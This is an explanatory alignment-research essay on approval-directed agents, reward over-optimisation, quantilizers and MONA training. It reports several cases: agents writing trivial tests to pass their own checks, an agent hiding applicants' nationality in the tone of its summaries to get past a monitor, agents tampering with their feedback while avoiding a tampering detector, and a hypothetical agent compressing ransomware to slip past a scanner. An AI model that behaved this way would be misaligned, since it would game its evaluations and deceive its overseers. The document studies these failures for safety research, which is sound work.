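The danger grows with search at a rate that depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. In RLHF, a reward model, which corresponds to V̂, learns to predict people's preferences, and the language model then learns to score well on it. Engineers usually penalise the language model for drifting from its original behaviour, because the reward model is more likely to be accurate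 near that behaviour. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the behaviour is unchanged and grows as the model favours outputs it used to produce rarely.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the errors have a heavy tail. A model can behave normally almost all the time and, very rarely, produce an output with an enormous error. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a million outputs. A model that produces such an output once in a thousand times raises its average predicted reward by about 1 or more, while its drift, measured as KL divergence, is only about 0.006 nats. By producing even larger errors even more rarely, the model can raise its average predicted reward without limit while the drift shrinks towards zero. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard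 deviation of 1, errors above 1,000 are so rare that producing them once in a thousand times requires a drift of about 500 nats.

With heavy-tailed errors, the true value of such a model's behaviour may be no higher than before training. With light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value, the true value can grow without limit as engineers relax the penalty. "Catastrophic" in the paper's title therefore means that the optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. If an action's error is unrelated to its value, choosing it for its error amounts to choosing at random. The symbols on the blackboard are also useless rather than harmful. In the one-in-a-million example the overrated actions were also terrible, but a critic of approval-direction has to argue separately that they would be. Turner's worst cases are plans that create another powerful AI to do the persuading.

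Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They plotted the rewards for 30,000 random strings of text fragments and for 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked normal, though one was ambiguous. They then searched directly for strings that the larger reward model scored highly. A language model that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is very little for about 13 nats of drift.

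These results suggest light tails, at least for small models of that period. But samples of this size would probably miss a one-in-a-million error, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice errors are probably not independent of the true value.

One remedy they mention is to cap the reward. Hugh's 0-to-1 scale already does this, so no single rating can dominate an average. But Arthur takes the highest-rated action. If the overseer model rates both a good action and a terrible one at nearly 1, the cap does not help Arthur choose between them.

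### Over-optimisation in trained models

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced the human judge with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answers it would score higher. A language model then wrote n answers to a question, and one of the smaller reward models picked the answer it rated highest.

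The true score rose with n at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000. According to the formula, the score peaks at d = α/2β and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with βd replaced by β log d.

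Ordinary independent noise cannot explain the fall, because in the calculation with the factor of 0.8, the true value always rises with the predicted value. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or some other effect was involved. Rare, badly overrated answers are one possibility, since they produce the same rise and fall in the table above.

More data and larger reward models gave better true scores, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons brought hardly any improvement. More surprisingly, a writing model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise noticeably more than one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between predicted and true scores was almost the same. This is some evidence that a more capable agent does not automatically exploit its grader more, but it is weak evidence about Arthur, because these models were probably not reasoning about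 how the grader worked.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences. The curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgements.

How much optimisation a given amount of data can support is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

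√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. The reason for the limit is simple. Someone who makes M comparisons sees at most 2M different answers and learns nothing about the rest in this simplified model. The best the agent can do is to pick the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum of that many draws grows only as √log M. When data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

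K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. For an agent that picks the best of n candidates, K is about log n − 1, so n should grow at most roughly in proportion to M. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter judge, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

In their mathematical model, people choose what to compare without knowing which answers are good. Christiano's Hugh is better placed because he reviews a random sample of what Arthur actually proposes, so his ratings fall mostly on the actions that the search favours, including the overrated ones. But if he reviews 1% of proposals, Arthur will on average carry out about a hundred actions of a given bad type before Hugh sees one, which may be tolerable for clumsy emails but not for actions that cause disasters.

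### Sampling instead of maximising

Arthur could limit the risk by considering fewer actions. If it picks from n random draws, no action is more than n times as likely as it would be in a single draw. A quantilizer, a design proposed by Jessica Taylor, gives a similar guarantee however good Arthur is at searching. The quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as a model of what Hugh might do. It ranks the actions by V̂, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random.

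Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so the quantilizer takes an action from it with probability p(a)/q and never takes any other. If C(a) is the harm an action does, which cannot be negative, then

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σₐ p(a)C(a).

The sum on the right is the expected harm of an action drawn from the trusted distribution, so a quantilizer multiplies that harm by at most 1/q. With q = 1%, a one-in-a-million disaster becomes at most a one-in-10,000 disaster, even if the overseer model gives every disaster its highest rating. In the earlier example, the ordinary actions in the top 1% are worth about 2.4 on average, which is slightly better than the best of 100 random actions, at the same risk.

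A limit on KL divergence does not protect against rare disasters in this way. Raising the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in a hundred requires a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, yet it cannot make any action more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

Quantilization depends on a suitable trusted distribution, and Turner doubts that one exists. If all possible plans are treated as equally likely, there may be no q for which most of the top plans are good. Using a model of Hugh is safer but limits what Arthur can achieve. If Hugh would think of a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% will choose it at most once in ten million. Lowering q to one in a million raises that limit to one in a thousand, but the guarantee would then allow a one-in-a-million disaster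 to become certain.

The guarantee also only limits harm and does not ensure any benefit. Kwa and colleagues analyse an agent that picks at random among all actions rated above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of V and their tail is heavy enough, the average true value of the agent's choices falls back to that of an ordinary action as the threshold rises.

### Whether Hugh would approve of the search

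In *In defense of maximization*, Christiano already concedes that an agent which maximises approval actively seeks out ways for approval and good consequences to diverge, but he does not consider this a reason to abandon the design. Hugh, the overseer, rates actions rather than consequences, which leaves the agent fewer loopholes to exploit. Other agents help Hugh find faults in a proposal, and he can have slightly weaker systems check the review process for vulnerabilities beforehand.

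These precautions mainly protect Hugh's own judgement (whether Arthur could manipulate him is a separate question). They improve V̂ only by improving the ratings Arthur learns from. If Arthur overrates an action that Hugh never reviews, Hugh's helpers have no chance to object.

Christiano's other reply is that Arthur should not search for errors in V̂ if it also chooses its internal steps by Hugh's approval, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. When writing to one of Hugh's suppliers, for example, Arthur could think next about what the supplier needs to know, or about which phrases raise the predicted rating for no good reason. The second might lead to a higher-rated letter, but Hugh would give that line of thought a low rating, so Arthur does not pursue it.

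Turner's own alternative, like Christiano's design, relies on an agent that directs its own search. Turner expects an agent that cares about diamonds to choose what to think about and to avoid lines of thought that would fool it, since being fooled produces no diamonds. This agent uses its values to direct the search, while Christiano's uses further predictions about Hugh.

Critics doubt that this removes the maximisation. One objection collected in IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* is that approval-direction is supposed to avoid the argmax because Hugh would disapprove of it, but until someone writes down the mathematics that replaces it, the design may amount to an argmax with the same problems. The objection has force, because applying the approval rule to internal step i means choosing the option with the highest predicted Vᵢ. This is also a maximisation, so it can select overrated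 thoughts just as maximising over actions can select overrated actions.

Even so, internal approval would make each search much smaller. If Arthur chooses among ten possible next thoughts, and one thought in a million is both harmful and overrated, the chance that the ten include such a thought is only 1 in 100,000. A long calculation might have 100,000 such steps, which raises the chance of meeting at least one bad thought to 63%. But Arthur can still drop a bad thought at the next step, provided the predictions for later steps do not share the error. An agent that searches ten million finished plans and carries out the winner has no later step at which to drop a bad plan.

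Christiano expects that the low-level routines which run without approval can be weaker than Hugh, which would make their attempts to exploit errors a smaller and more familiar problem.

It is harder to see how to build such an agent with current training methods. Gradient descent adjusts a network's internal workings to improve the score of its output, and Hugh doesn't rate the individual internal steps. Christiano asked whether engineers could change the process to apply feedback to those steps, and later said that internal approval was not really relevant to AI built with existing techniques. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes proposes a mechanism for a different, brain-like kind of AI, based on the pride people take in being honest when those they admire value honesty.

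## The case for short-sighted training on approval that ignores outcomes

Hugh can't rate Arthur's individual thoughts under gradient descent, but he can rate each step, such as an email or a block of code, in a longer task. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", presents a training method based on such ratings. It cites Christiano's 2014 proposal as a forerunner.

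On this view, what Hugh bases his approval on matters more than how accurate it is. If he rates an action by what he expects it to lead to, and never by what it actually led to, training rewards only long-term plans that make sense to him. His forecasts can then be fairly poor without making Arthur dangerous.

### Foresight from Hugh instead of from training

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward through behaviour the designers did not want. Sometimes one action is enough, as when a chatbot flatters its user and gets a high rating. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that produce a high reward only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks much harder to detect, because an early action can spoil the evaluation of a later one or lead to situations that no human has seen before.

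Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. In the ordinary version, the agent learns to choose, in situation sᵢ, the action that maximises the immediate reward plus everything that follows:

choice = argmaxₐ E[r(sᵢ, a) + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA removes the later rewards and adds a forecast:

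choice = argmaxₐ [rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)]

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Without rᴵ, this is close to Christiano's rule, with Hugh's forecast as the rating.

In a companion post, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways that training can lead an agent to act for the future. The reward can already include someone's judgement of the future, or the training process can carry later rewards back to the earlier actions that made them possible. MONA uses only the first. Most of the power of reinforcement learning comes from the second, but it also produces strategies that nobody understands.

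Suppose an agent has to earn money online and discovers that it can send ransomware. Its overseer never thought of this, but runs a scanner that catches malicious code in outgoing messages. If the engineers penalize the agent for the scanner's alarms in ordinary training, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the compressed version eventually brings in money. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the overseer thinks it is useful, so the overseer does not need to have foreseen this trick.

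### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues make this argument precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. An agent has a "control incentive" over a variable if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to something that counts towards its score.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state in the task. The rewards from all these states count, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. Under MONA, only the current reward and the current approval count towards the choice of an action. By Theorem 3.1 in the paper, the agent then has an incentive to control the state its action directly produces, the current reward and the approval, but not any later state or reward.

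*Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent trained to imitate a person. The agent might give him an unusually simple plan, because his behaviour would then be easier to imitate later. Under short-sighted training, only the current step counts, so the agent gains nothing by doing this.

The proof is short largely because the diagram has no arrow from later states to the approval. If Hugh waited to see what happened before rating the action, there would be such an arrow, and Arthur would again have an incentive to control later states. The theorem does not remove Arthur's incentive to make his current action look better to Hugh than it is, so the problem of overrated actions remains within each step.

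### An earlier attempt to protect the rating

An action can also corrupt the rating it receives, for example by changing the record where Hugh's ratings are stored. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by separating the action Arthur takes from the action Hugh rates. At each step, Arthur draws two actions independently from the same policy. He carries out one and asks Hugh to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

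Suppose Arthur can either work, which Hugh rates 1, or press a button, which Hugh rates 0 but which adds 100 to the next rating the system records. If Arthur asks about the action he is taking, working gets a recorded rating of 1 and pressing the button gets 100, so he learns to press it. Now suppose Arthur chooses the action he takes independently of the action he asks Hugh to rate, and presses the button 10% of the time. The button then adds an average of 10 to the rating of either action. Working averages 11 and pressing averages 10, so training favours working.

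Uesato and colleagues tested short-sighted training on approval in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can tamper with it by pushing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes. Training one step at a time on approval reduced this to 18% or 26%, depending on the learning algorithm, and decoupling reduced it further, to 6% or 12%. An agent whose feedback was out of reach still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the tampering that remained at the lowest rate was probably mostly accidental.

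The drop from 78% before any decoupling is evidence for short-sighted training. Those agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for them. Penalising detected tampering worked much worse. An agent trained that way tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the detector.

The protection assumes that tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. An action that raises only its own rating breaks this assumption, as when Arthur persuades Hugh that persuasion is good. These experiments also used approval from a network trained on the true rewards, so they do not test how well the method works with an overseer who makes mistakes.

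### An agent that writes its own tests

MONA's two main experiments use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. In the first, the agent reads a programming problem and writes ten test cases, each an input with the correct output. It then writes a program and earns up to 1 point for the share of its own tests that the program passes. It also earns up to 0.1 points for the tests themselves, based on whether another language model considers them valid and correct, with no check on whether they cover the problem.

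Suppose wide-ranging tests and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1 in the first step, and the agent's program then passes 70% of the wide-ranging tests or all of the trivial ones. Ignoring a penalty for long programs, trivial tests earn 1.1 over the two steps and wide-ranging tests earn 0.8, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, which are equal, so it does not favour the trivial ones.

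When asked to sort a list of numbers after about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list. It scored lower on its own tests than the ordinary agent did on its own, but higher on a separate set of good tests that neither agent had seen in training.

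Both agents tried trivial tests during training, so MONA did not succeed merely because its agent never discovered them. But the reward gave no credit for varied tests either. The MONA agent presumably wrote varied tests because the underlying model already tended to, and a model without that tendency might not have.

Farquhar and colleagues had to set up the experiment carefully to see any effect, because Gemini was already good at such problems. They told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, which left room for training to improve its answers. They acknowledge that this prompt probably changed what the agent explored.

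### Nationality in the tone of a summary

In the second experiment, the agent reads an invented loan application, summarises the relevant facts, and then uses only that summary to decide whether to grant the loan. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Judging applicants by whether their income exceeded their expenses gave the correct answer only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

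A second language model monitored the summaries and penalised any reference to nationality, however indirect. Both agents learned to avoid the penalty almost completely. The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, while the ordinary agent scored well above that. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

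The ordinary agent had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described this as a very low ratio of debt to income when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little money left over when she was English. Each remark looks like normal commentary, and the monitor had no obvious reason to object.

The monitor may not have caused the agent to hide its reasoning. In one run the experimenters accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still hid its reasoning. They suspect that Gemini tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the experiment. The reward for the final decision encouraged the use of nationality, and MONA does not pass that reward back to the summary.

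### When approval came from the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues then kept the short-sighted training but changed the source of approval. They gave the summary to a copy of the model that no longer learned and had it decide on the loan. The score for that decision replaced a language model's judgment of the summary as the approval.

The hacking returned, with the agent again learning to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. That tone led the frozen model to make the decisions that scored well. The agent was still optimising a single step and could not coordinate with its later steps, but it could exploit how another model would react.

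This may be the paper's most important result for approval-directed agents. The frozen model's score was arguably a better guide to how a summary would perform than anyone's opinion of it, but training on that score produced worse behaviour. An overseer model that predicts Hugh's judgement of an action is therefore safer than one that predicts the action's eventual score, even if the second predicts the score more accurately. Christiano also wanted Hugh to judge the action rather than its consequences, but he let the imagined Hugh use hindsight. If that hindsight includes the results of Arthur's plan, MONA's argument no longer applies.

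### Six ways to construct approval

The paper ranks six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In the most cautious one, Hugh imagines finishing the task himself after Arthur's action and approves if the action would help him. He doesn't approve a step that only a cleverer agent could exploit. This is very restrictive, because Hugh must be able to complete every plan he approves.

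Judging a plan is easier than inventing it and carrying it out. So Hugh can instead estimate how useful an action would be if Arthur continued the task, without seeing what Arthur does next. The two main experiments used this kind of approval, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases.

Hugh might also leave the forecasting to a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. In the loan task, traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high score but wouldn't need to tell Hugh why. He would base his approval on their forecast and reward the hack without knowing it existed.

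The other three sources use results instead of forecasts. Hugh could complete the task himself, in a realistic simulator or in the real world, and base his approval on the score he gets. This prevents hacks that Hugh would almost never carry out, but Arthur can still nudge him into completing one by accident, much as the agent nudged the frozen model. The protection is weaker if Arthur completes the task in the simulator. Arthur cannot learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks, but a perfect simulator would give him nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. If Hugh instead lets Arthur finish the task in the real world, waits for the final reward and credits each action with its share, he is doing ordinary reinforcement learning by hand.

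### How good the forecasts have to be

Two further results in the paper show how Arthur's performance depends on Hugh's forecasts. Arthur's short-sighted choices are optimal if Hugh rates each action by its immediate reward plus the reward that an optimal agent would go on to collect. If Hugh instead adds the reward he himself would go on to collect, Arthur does at least as well as Hugh from any starting point. In chess, Arthur would then choose each move as if Hugh were going to play the rest of the game, and would do at least as well as a perfect imitation of Hugh.

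Both results assume exact forecasts, but the approval in the experiments was crude. The test grader ignored coverage, and the loan monitor checked only nationality. MONA's agents still learned to do both tasks reasonably well, though the tasks were short and the second step had its own reward.

In the comments on the companion post, Shah describes how an agent might complete a longer task despite the overseer's mistakes. Suppose the agent is booking a restaurant table, and the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu". The overseer can see what has happened so far, so he should next approve of going back, and then of clicking "Book". Shah expects an agent trained this way to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which seems safe to him and should prevent some silly errors.

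The example works because a wrong click is harmless. If one action can do serious damage, Hugh has to judge that action correctly, however short-sighted the training is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step too small to have unacceptable effects. They do not know how small the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman agent.

### Flattery and move 37

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. A chatbot that earns approval by agreeing with its user will keep doing so. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test, until a penalty for long programs outweighed the benefit. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones and more likely to be useless than dangerous. They call this a pragmatic argument and want to combine MONA with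 better methods of evaluating individual actions.

Some researchers propose to reduce flattery by showing the rater a simulation of what happens after the user takes the chatbot's advice. This could expose bad advice that sounds good, but it could conflict with MONA because it bases approval on outcomes, which makes multi-step hacks possible again. Farquhar and colleagues would rather base ratings on foresight and deal with flattery in other ways.

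MONA also gives up good strategies that nobody would have approved of. In 2016, top players at first took move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol for a blunder. They recognised AlphaGo's move as brilliant only after the game. Like the approval-directed chess player, an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to make such a move. It could still work faster than people, or think of a new strategy and explain to Hugh why it would work.

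In Go, giving up surprising strategies would be pointless, since the rules define winning exactly and a surprising move that wins is a good move. When the reward is imperfect, a surprising strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and Hugh may have no way to tell which. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues saw MONA as preparation for agents whose reward hacks people would miss. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because people could still catch and correct those systems' hacks.

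### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the drawbacks of short-sighted training outweighed its benefits. Such training does not make an agent's thinking short-sighted. If Hugh's approval correctly reflects the long-term value of each action, Arthur has to think about the long term to predict it.

Ngo also pointed out that any approval signal can be converted into an ordinary reward that favours the same behaviour. Let M(s, a) be Hugh's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. The reward is

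r = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An ordinary agent values an action at its reward plus γ times the value of the best action afterwards. With this reward the second term cancels, and the agent values each action at exactly M(s, a). So if Hugh's approval is safe to maximise one step at a time, an equally safe reward exists for a far-sighted agent.

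Shah replied that a small mistake in approval is less dangerous than a small mistake in a reward, much as Christiano and Turner had argued. In one well-known case, an agent steering a boat in a racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each action would not have approved of the circling.

Ngo was not convinced that useful approval would be so benign. Suppose Hugh approves of whatever he expects to produce the most berries. Seizing land produces berries, so an agent that maximises his approval has the same reason to seize land as one that maximises berries. Shah answered that Hugh would disapprove when he saw the agent trying to take over the world. Turner again doubted that separate judgements would add up to a dangerous plan. Ngo replied that the judgements are not really separate if Hugh bases all of them on which action he expects to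 produce the most berries.

Shah and Ngo also disagreed about when Hugh should give his ratings. If Arthur sends an email, ordinary training can reward him once the reply arrives, whereas Hugh has to decide immediately whether the email was good. Shah suggested that Hugh could watch the whole task and rate the actions afterwards. Ngo objected that if a series of manipulative steps led Hugh to believe the result was wonderful, he would then approve of every step. MONA accepts this objection and forbids ratings based on the outcome, and the experiment with the frozen model supports the objection. The drawback, as Ngo noted, is that Hugh has to forecast what the email will do.

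By the end of the exchange, Shah thought the main disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. He expected that the overseer, with AI assistance, would be more capable than the agent and so would have other ways to judge its actions.

Ngo's point about thinking also appears in MONA's list of limitations. Training may produce an agent with goals of its own, and such an agent could choose a single action that commits its future selves to those goals. MONA's objective neither rewards nor prevents this. A series of steps that each look best to Hugh could also lead to a multi-step hack by chance, though Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for one.

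### Language-model training since MONA

Much recent work on language-model agents makes more use of outcomes. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) addresses a practical problem: it is hard to tell from a single reward at the end of a long task which steps led to it. The method has the language model look back from a successful result and judge how much each step contributed. On MONA's scale, this is close to recreating ordinary reinforcement learning.

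Other researchers keep ratings for each step but change how training combines them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes work that identifies adding up future step ratings as a primary cause of hacking, because an agent can make up for a bad step with several that merely look good. Valuing an action by the lowest rating that follows it substantially reduces the problem. An agent trained this way still looks ahead, so it keeps some of the incentives that MONA removes. The survey also notes that rating every step accurately requires expertise and careful labelling, a difficulty that MONA shares.

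*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the methods for dealing with multi-step deception. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a direct follow-up to the original MONA paper, returns to a small grid world from that paper and treats the choice between sources of approval as an open problem.

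## The case for an overseer imagined inside the agent's own motives

Even with short-sighted training, Arthur can gain by making its current action look better to Hugh than it is. Another approach is to build an agent that dislikes the deception itself. While considering a plan to mislead the real Hugh, such an agent consults an imagined Hugh, who objects.

### Judging a plan by present standards

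Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, compares this approach with the solution to a simpler problem in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). Suppose an agent's utility function gives 1 point for each cup of tea. The agent can make ten cups, or it can rewrite the function so that it always returns 1,000. An agent that picks the plan with the highest resulting output will rewrite the function. This kind of tampering is called wireheading.

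An "observation-utility agent" evaluates each plan with the utility function it has now. A plan to rewrite that function scores 0 because it makes no tea, so the agent makes ten cups instead, without needing a special rule against tampering. Demski thinks such rules work badly, because designers would have to list every trick in advance while the agent keeps getting smarter. Uesato and colleagues found evidence for this when their agents learned to tamper without setting off the detector.

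Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when the score depends on a person's opinion, because the agent can then leave its utility function alone and work on the person. Suppose an experiment has failed. If Arthur reports this honestly, Hugh will rate the report 0.6. If Arthur first brainwashes Hugh into admiring everything it does, Hugh will rate the result 1. But Hugh as he is now would rate the brainwashing plan close to 0. The two kinds of agent follow different rules:

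manipulative choice = argmaxₐ E[rating by Hugh as he will be after a]

approval-directed choice = argmaxₐ E[rating of a by Hugh as he is now]

The second rule solves the hard problem the same way the observation-utility agent solves the easy one. However, the tea-making agent has its utility function in memory and can run it exactly, whereas Arthur has only a learned model of Hugh. Demski worries about whether anyone can trust that model, and whether approval-directed agents can compete with systems that plan ahead.

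### Pride as a working example

Byrnes took up Demski's comparison in March 2026. He does not expect Christiano's own methods for building approval-directed agents, called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), to work well. In IDA, a person and several AI assistants together train a more capable AI. Byrnes studies hypothetical "brain-like" AI, which would learn roughly as the human brain does. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he argues that people already behave like approval-directed agents when they act out of pride.

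His example is a man called Alex, who takes pride in his honesty because he greatly admires someone, also called Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. He may be sure that the trick would work, and the real Hugh would then be impressed. But the Hugh Alex imagines is appalled by the plan as soon as Alex thinks of it, so the plan feels bad and Alex drops it.

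Byrnes attributes this to "Approval Reward", which he believes is part of the brain's innate reward system. In its simplest form, as he describes it in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), when two people are paying attention to each other and one seems pleased, the other feels good too. After enough of these experiences, a person also enjoys imagining the reaction of someone who isn't there, and Byrnes thinks pride grows out of this. The pleasure or shame comes while the person is thinking about the plan, so it can influence the choice even if nobody finds out.

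Byrnes adds in a footnote that Alex may play the trick despite Hugh's imagined disapproval if other considerations outweigh his dislike of it. For example, he goes ahead if he values what the trick brings him at 10 and the shame at −6. Under Christiano's rule, by contrast, predicted approval is the only consideration.

According to another footnote, Alex only has to believe that Hugh values honesty. If Hugh is secretly a liar, Alex's mistaken belief keeps Alex honest, and a more accurate one might not. The protection therefore depends on the values Alex imagines the overseer has, and accuracy helps only if the real overseer deserves Alex's admiration.

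Byrnes claims that human pride shows that the approval-directed design is compatible with powerful general intelligence. He does not claim to know how to build a safe AI from it, and he answers "I don't know!" when he asks himself whether the analogy leads to a complete plan.

### The two problems Byrnes leaves open

The first problem was the gap between the learned stand-in and the real overseer. Pride makes this gap more serious, because an error in the overseer model becomes an error in what the agent wants. If Arthur wrongly imagines that Hugh admires ruthless bargaining, Arthur will be proud of bargaining ruthlessly. A wide search for plans that please the imagined Hugh would also tend to find such errors, as Turner's example of the boy and the blackboard showed.

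The second problem is that the imagined overseer knows no more than the real one. The real Hugh can check whether a finished machine works even if he can't follow Arthur's reasoning, but the imagined Hugh has to judge the idea before the machine exists. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is inventing new nanotechnology and considering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that means nothing to its supervisor. If the imagined Hugh rejects every idea he can't understand, the research stops, but if he approves them all, he provides no protection.

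One commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated overseer understands. The AI built its strange concepts out of simpler ones, so it may be able to lead Hugh through the same steps, and Hugh should reject the plan if the AI can't. This would help with plans whose reasoning has a simple structure, but less with hard-to-explain skills like flying Christiano's drone.

### Whether imagined approval needs feedback

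In the comments, Byrnes said that the person whose approval matters need not exist. A physicist might take pride in behaving as Jesus or a cartoon character would want, although neither can assess string theory. A commenter objected that no feedback corrects this imagined approval if it diverges from what is good. The commenter also could not think of anyone working in philosophy or long-term strategy who was motivated mainly by the approval of imaginary people, and thought that people in those fields mostly wanted the approval of real people.

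Byrnes replied that he was not offering a plan, and that it did not matter to him what people mainly do. If a few people sometimes act from a motive, brains can produce it, and he can try to find out how. The Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without building an aeroplane that looked like a bird. He believes that some people stay true to their idea of themselves even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. They learned this motive through a lifetime of other people's approval, but are not scheming to get more.

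This is a good answer to the suspicion that pride is just a disguised wish for praise. But it doesn't supply the missing feedback, and in one way it strengthens the objection, because if Arthur's pride can withstand the contempt of everyone Arthur cares about, it can also withstand the real Hugh's disapproval when Arthur has misunderstood him.

Byrnes returned to the question in July 2026 in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, through a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that people start to think and behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble despite having plenty of power for thirty years. The optimist adds that people may need occasional contact with reality because of some setting in the brain that engineers could change in a machine.

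The pessimist doubts it because of a dilemma about when to stop learning from feedback. If Arthur keeps learning from Hugh's reactions, new technology will eventually create situations where those reactions no longer reflect what the designers intended, and Arthur will follow them anyway. If Arthur stops learning at some point, its values stay fixed while its understanding of the world changes, so the values gradually lose their meaning. For instance, a fixed dislike of opening Hugh's letters would give little guidance about an AI that can work out their contents without opening them. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but he leans towards continuing to learn, partly because people already live that way.

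### Honest, or good at seeming honest

By July, Byrnes also doubted that an AI would pick up Alex's kind of honesty from an overseer's approval. He distinguishes two ways of becoming proud of something, using the example of Bob, a wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" path, Bob's friends admire knowledge of wine, so he learns about it. On the "desire-first" path, Bob already loves wine, comes to admire other people who love it, and then takes pride in being like them.

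An AI that learns from Hugh's approval is on the person-first path. Engineers can choose whom it admires, but they have little control over which of Hugh's preferences it learns from him. Hugh expressed approval in every case where he approved, but some of those cases had nothing to do with honesty. Byrnes therefore expects the AI to learn to come across well, which he thinks is easier to learn than honesty because how the AI comes across helps it predict Hugh's immediate reaction. Such an AI would willingly lie for approval, like the manipulative agent in Demski's comparison.

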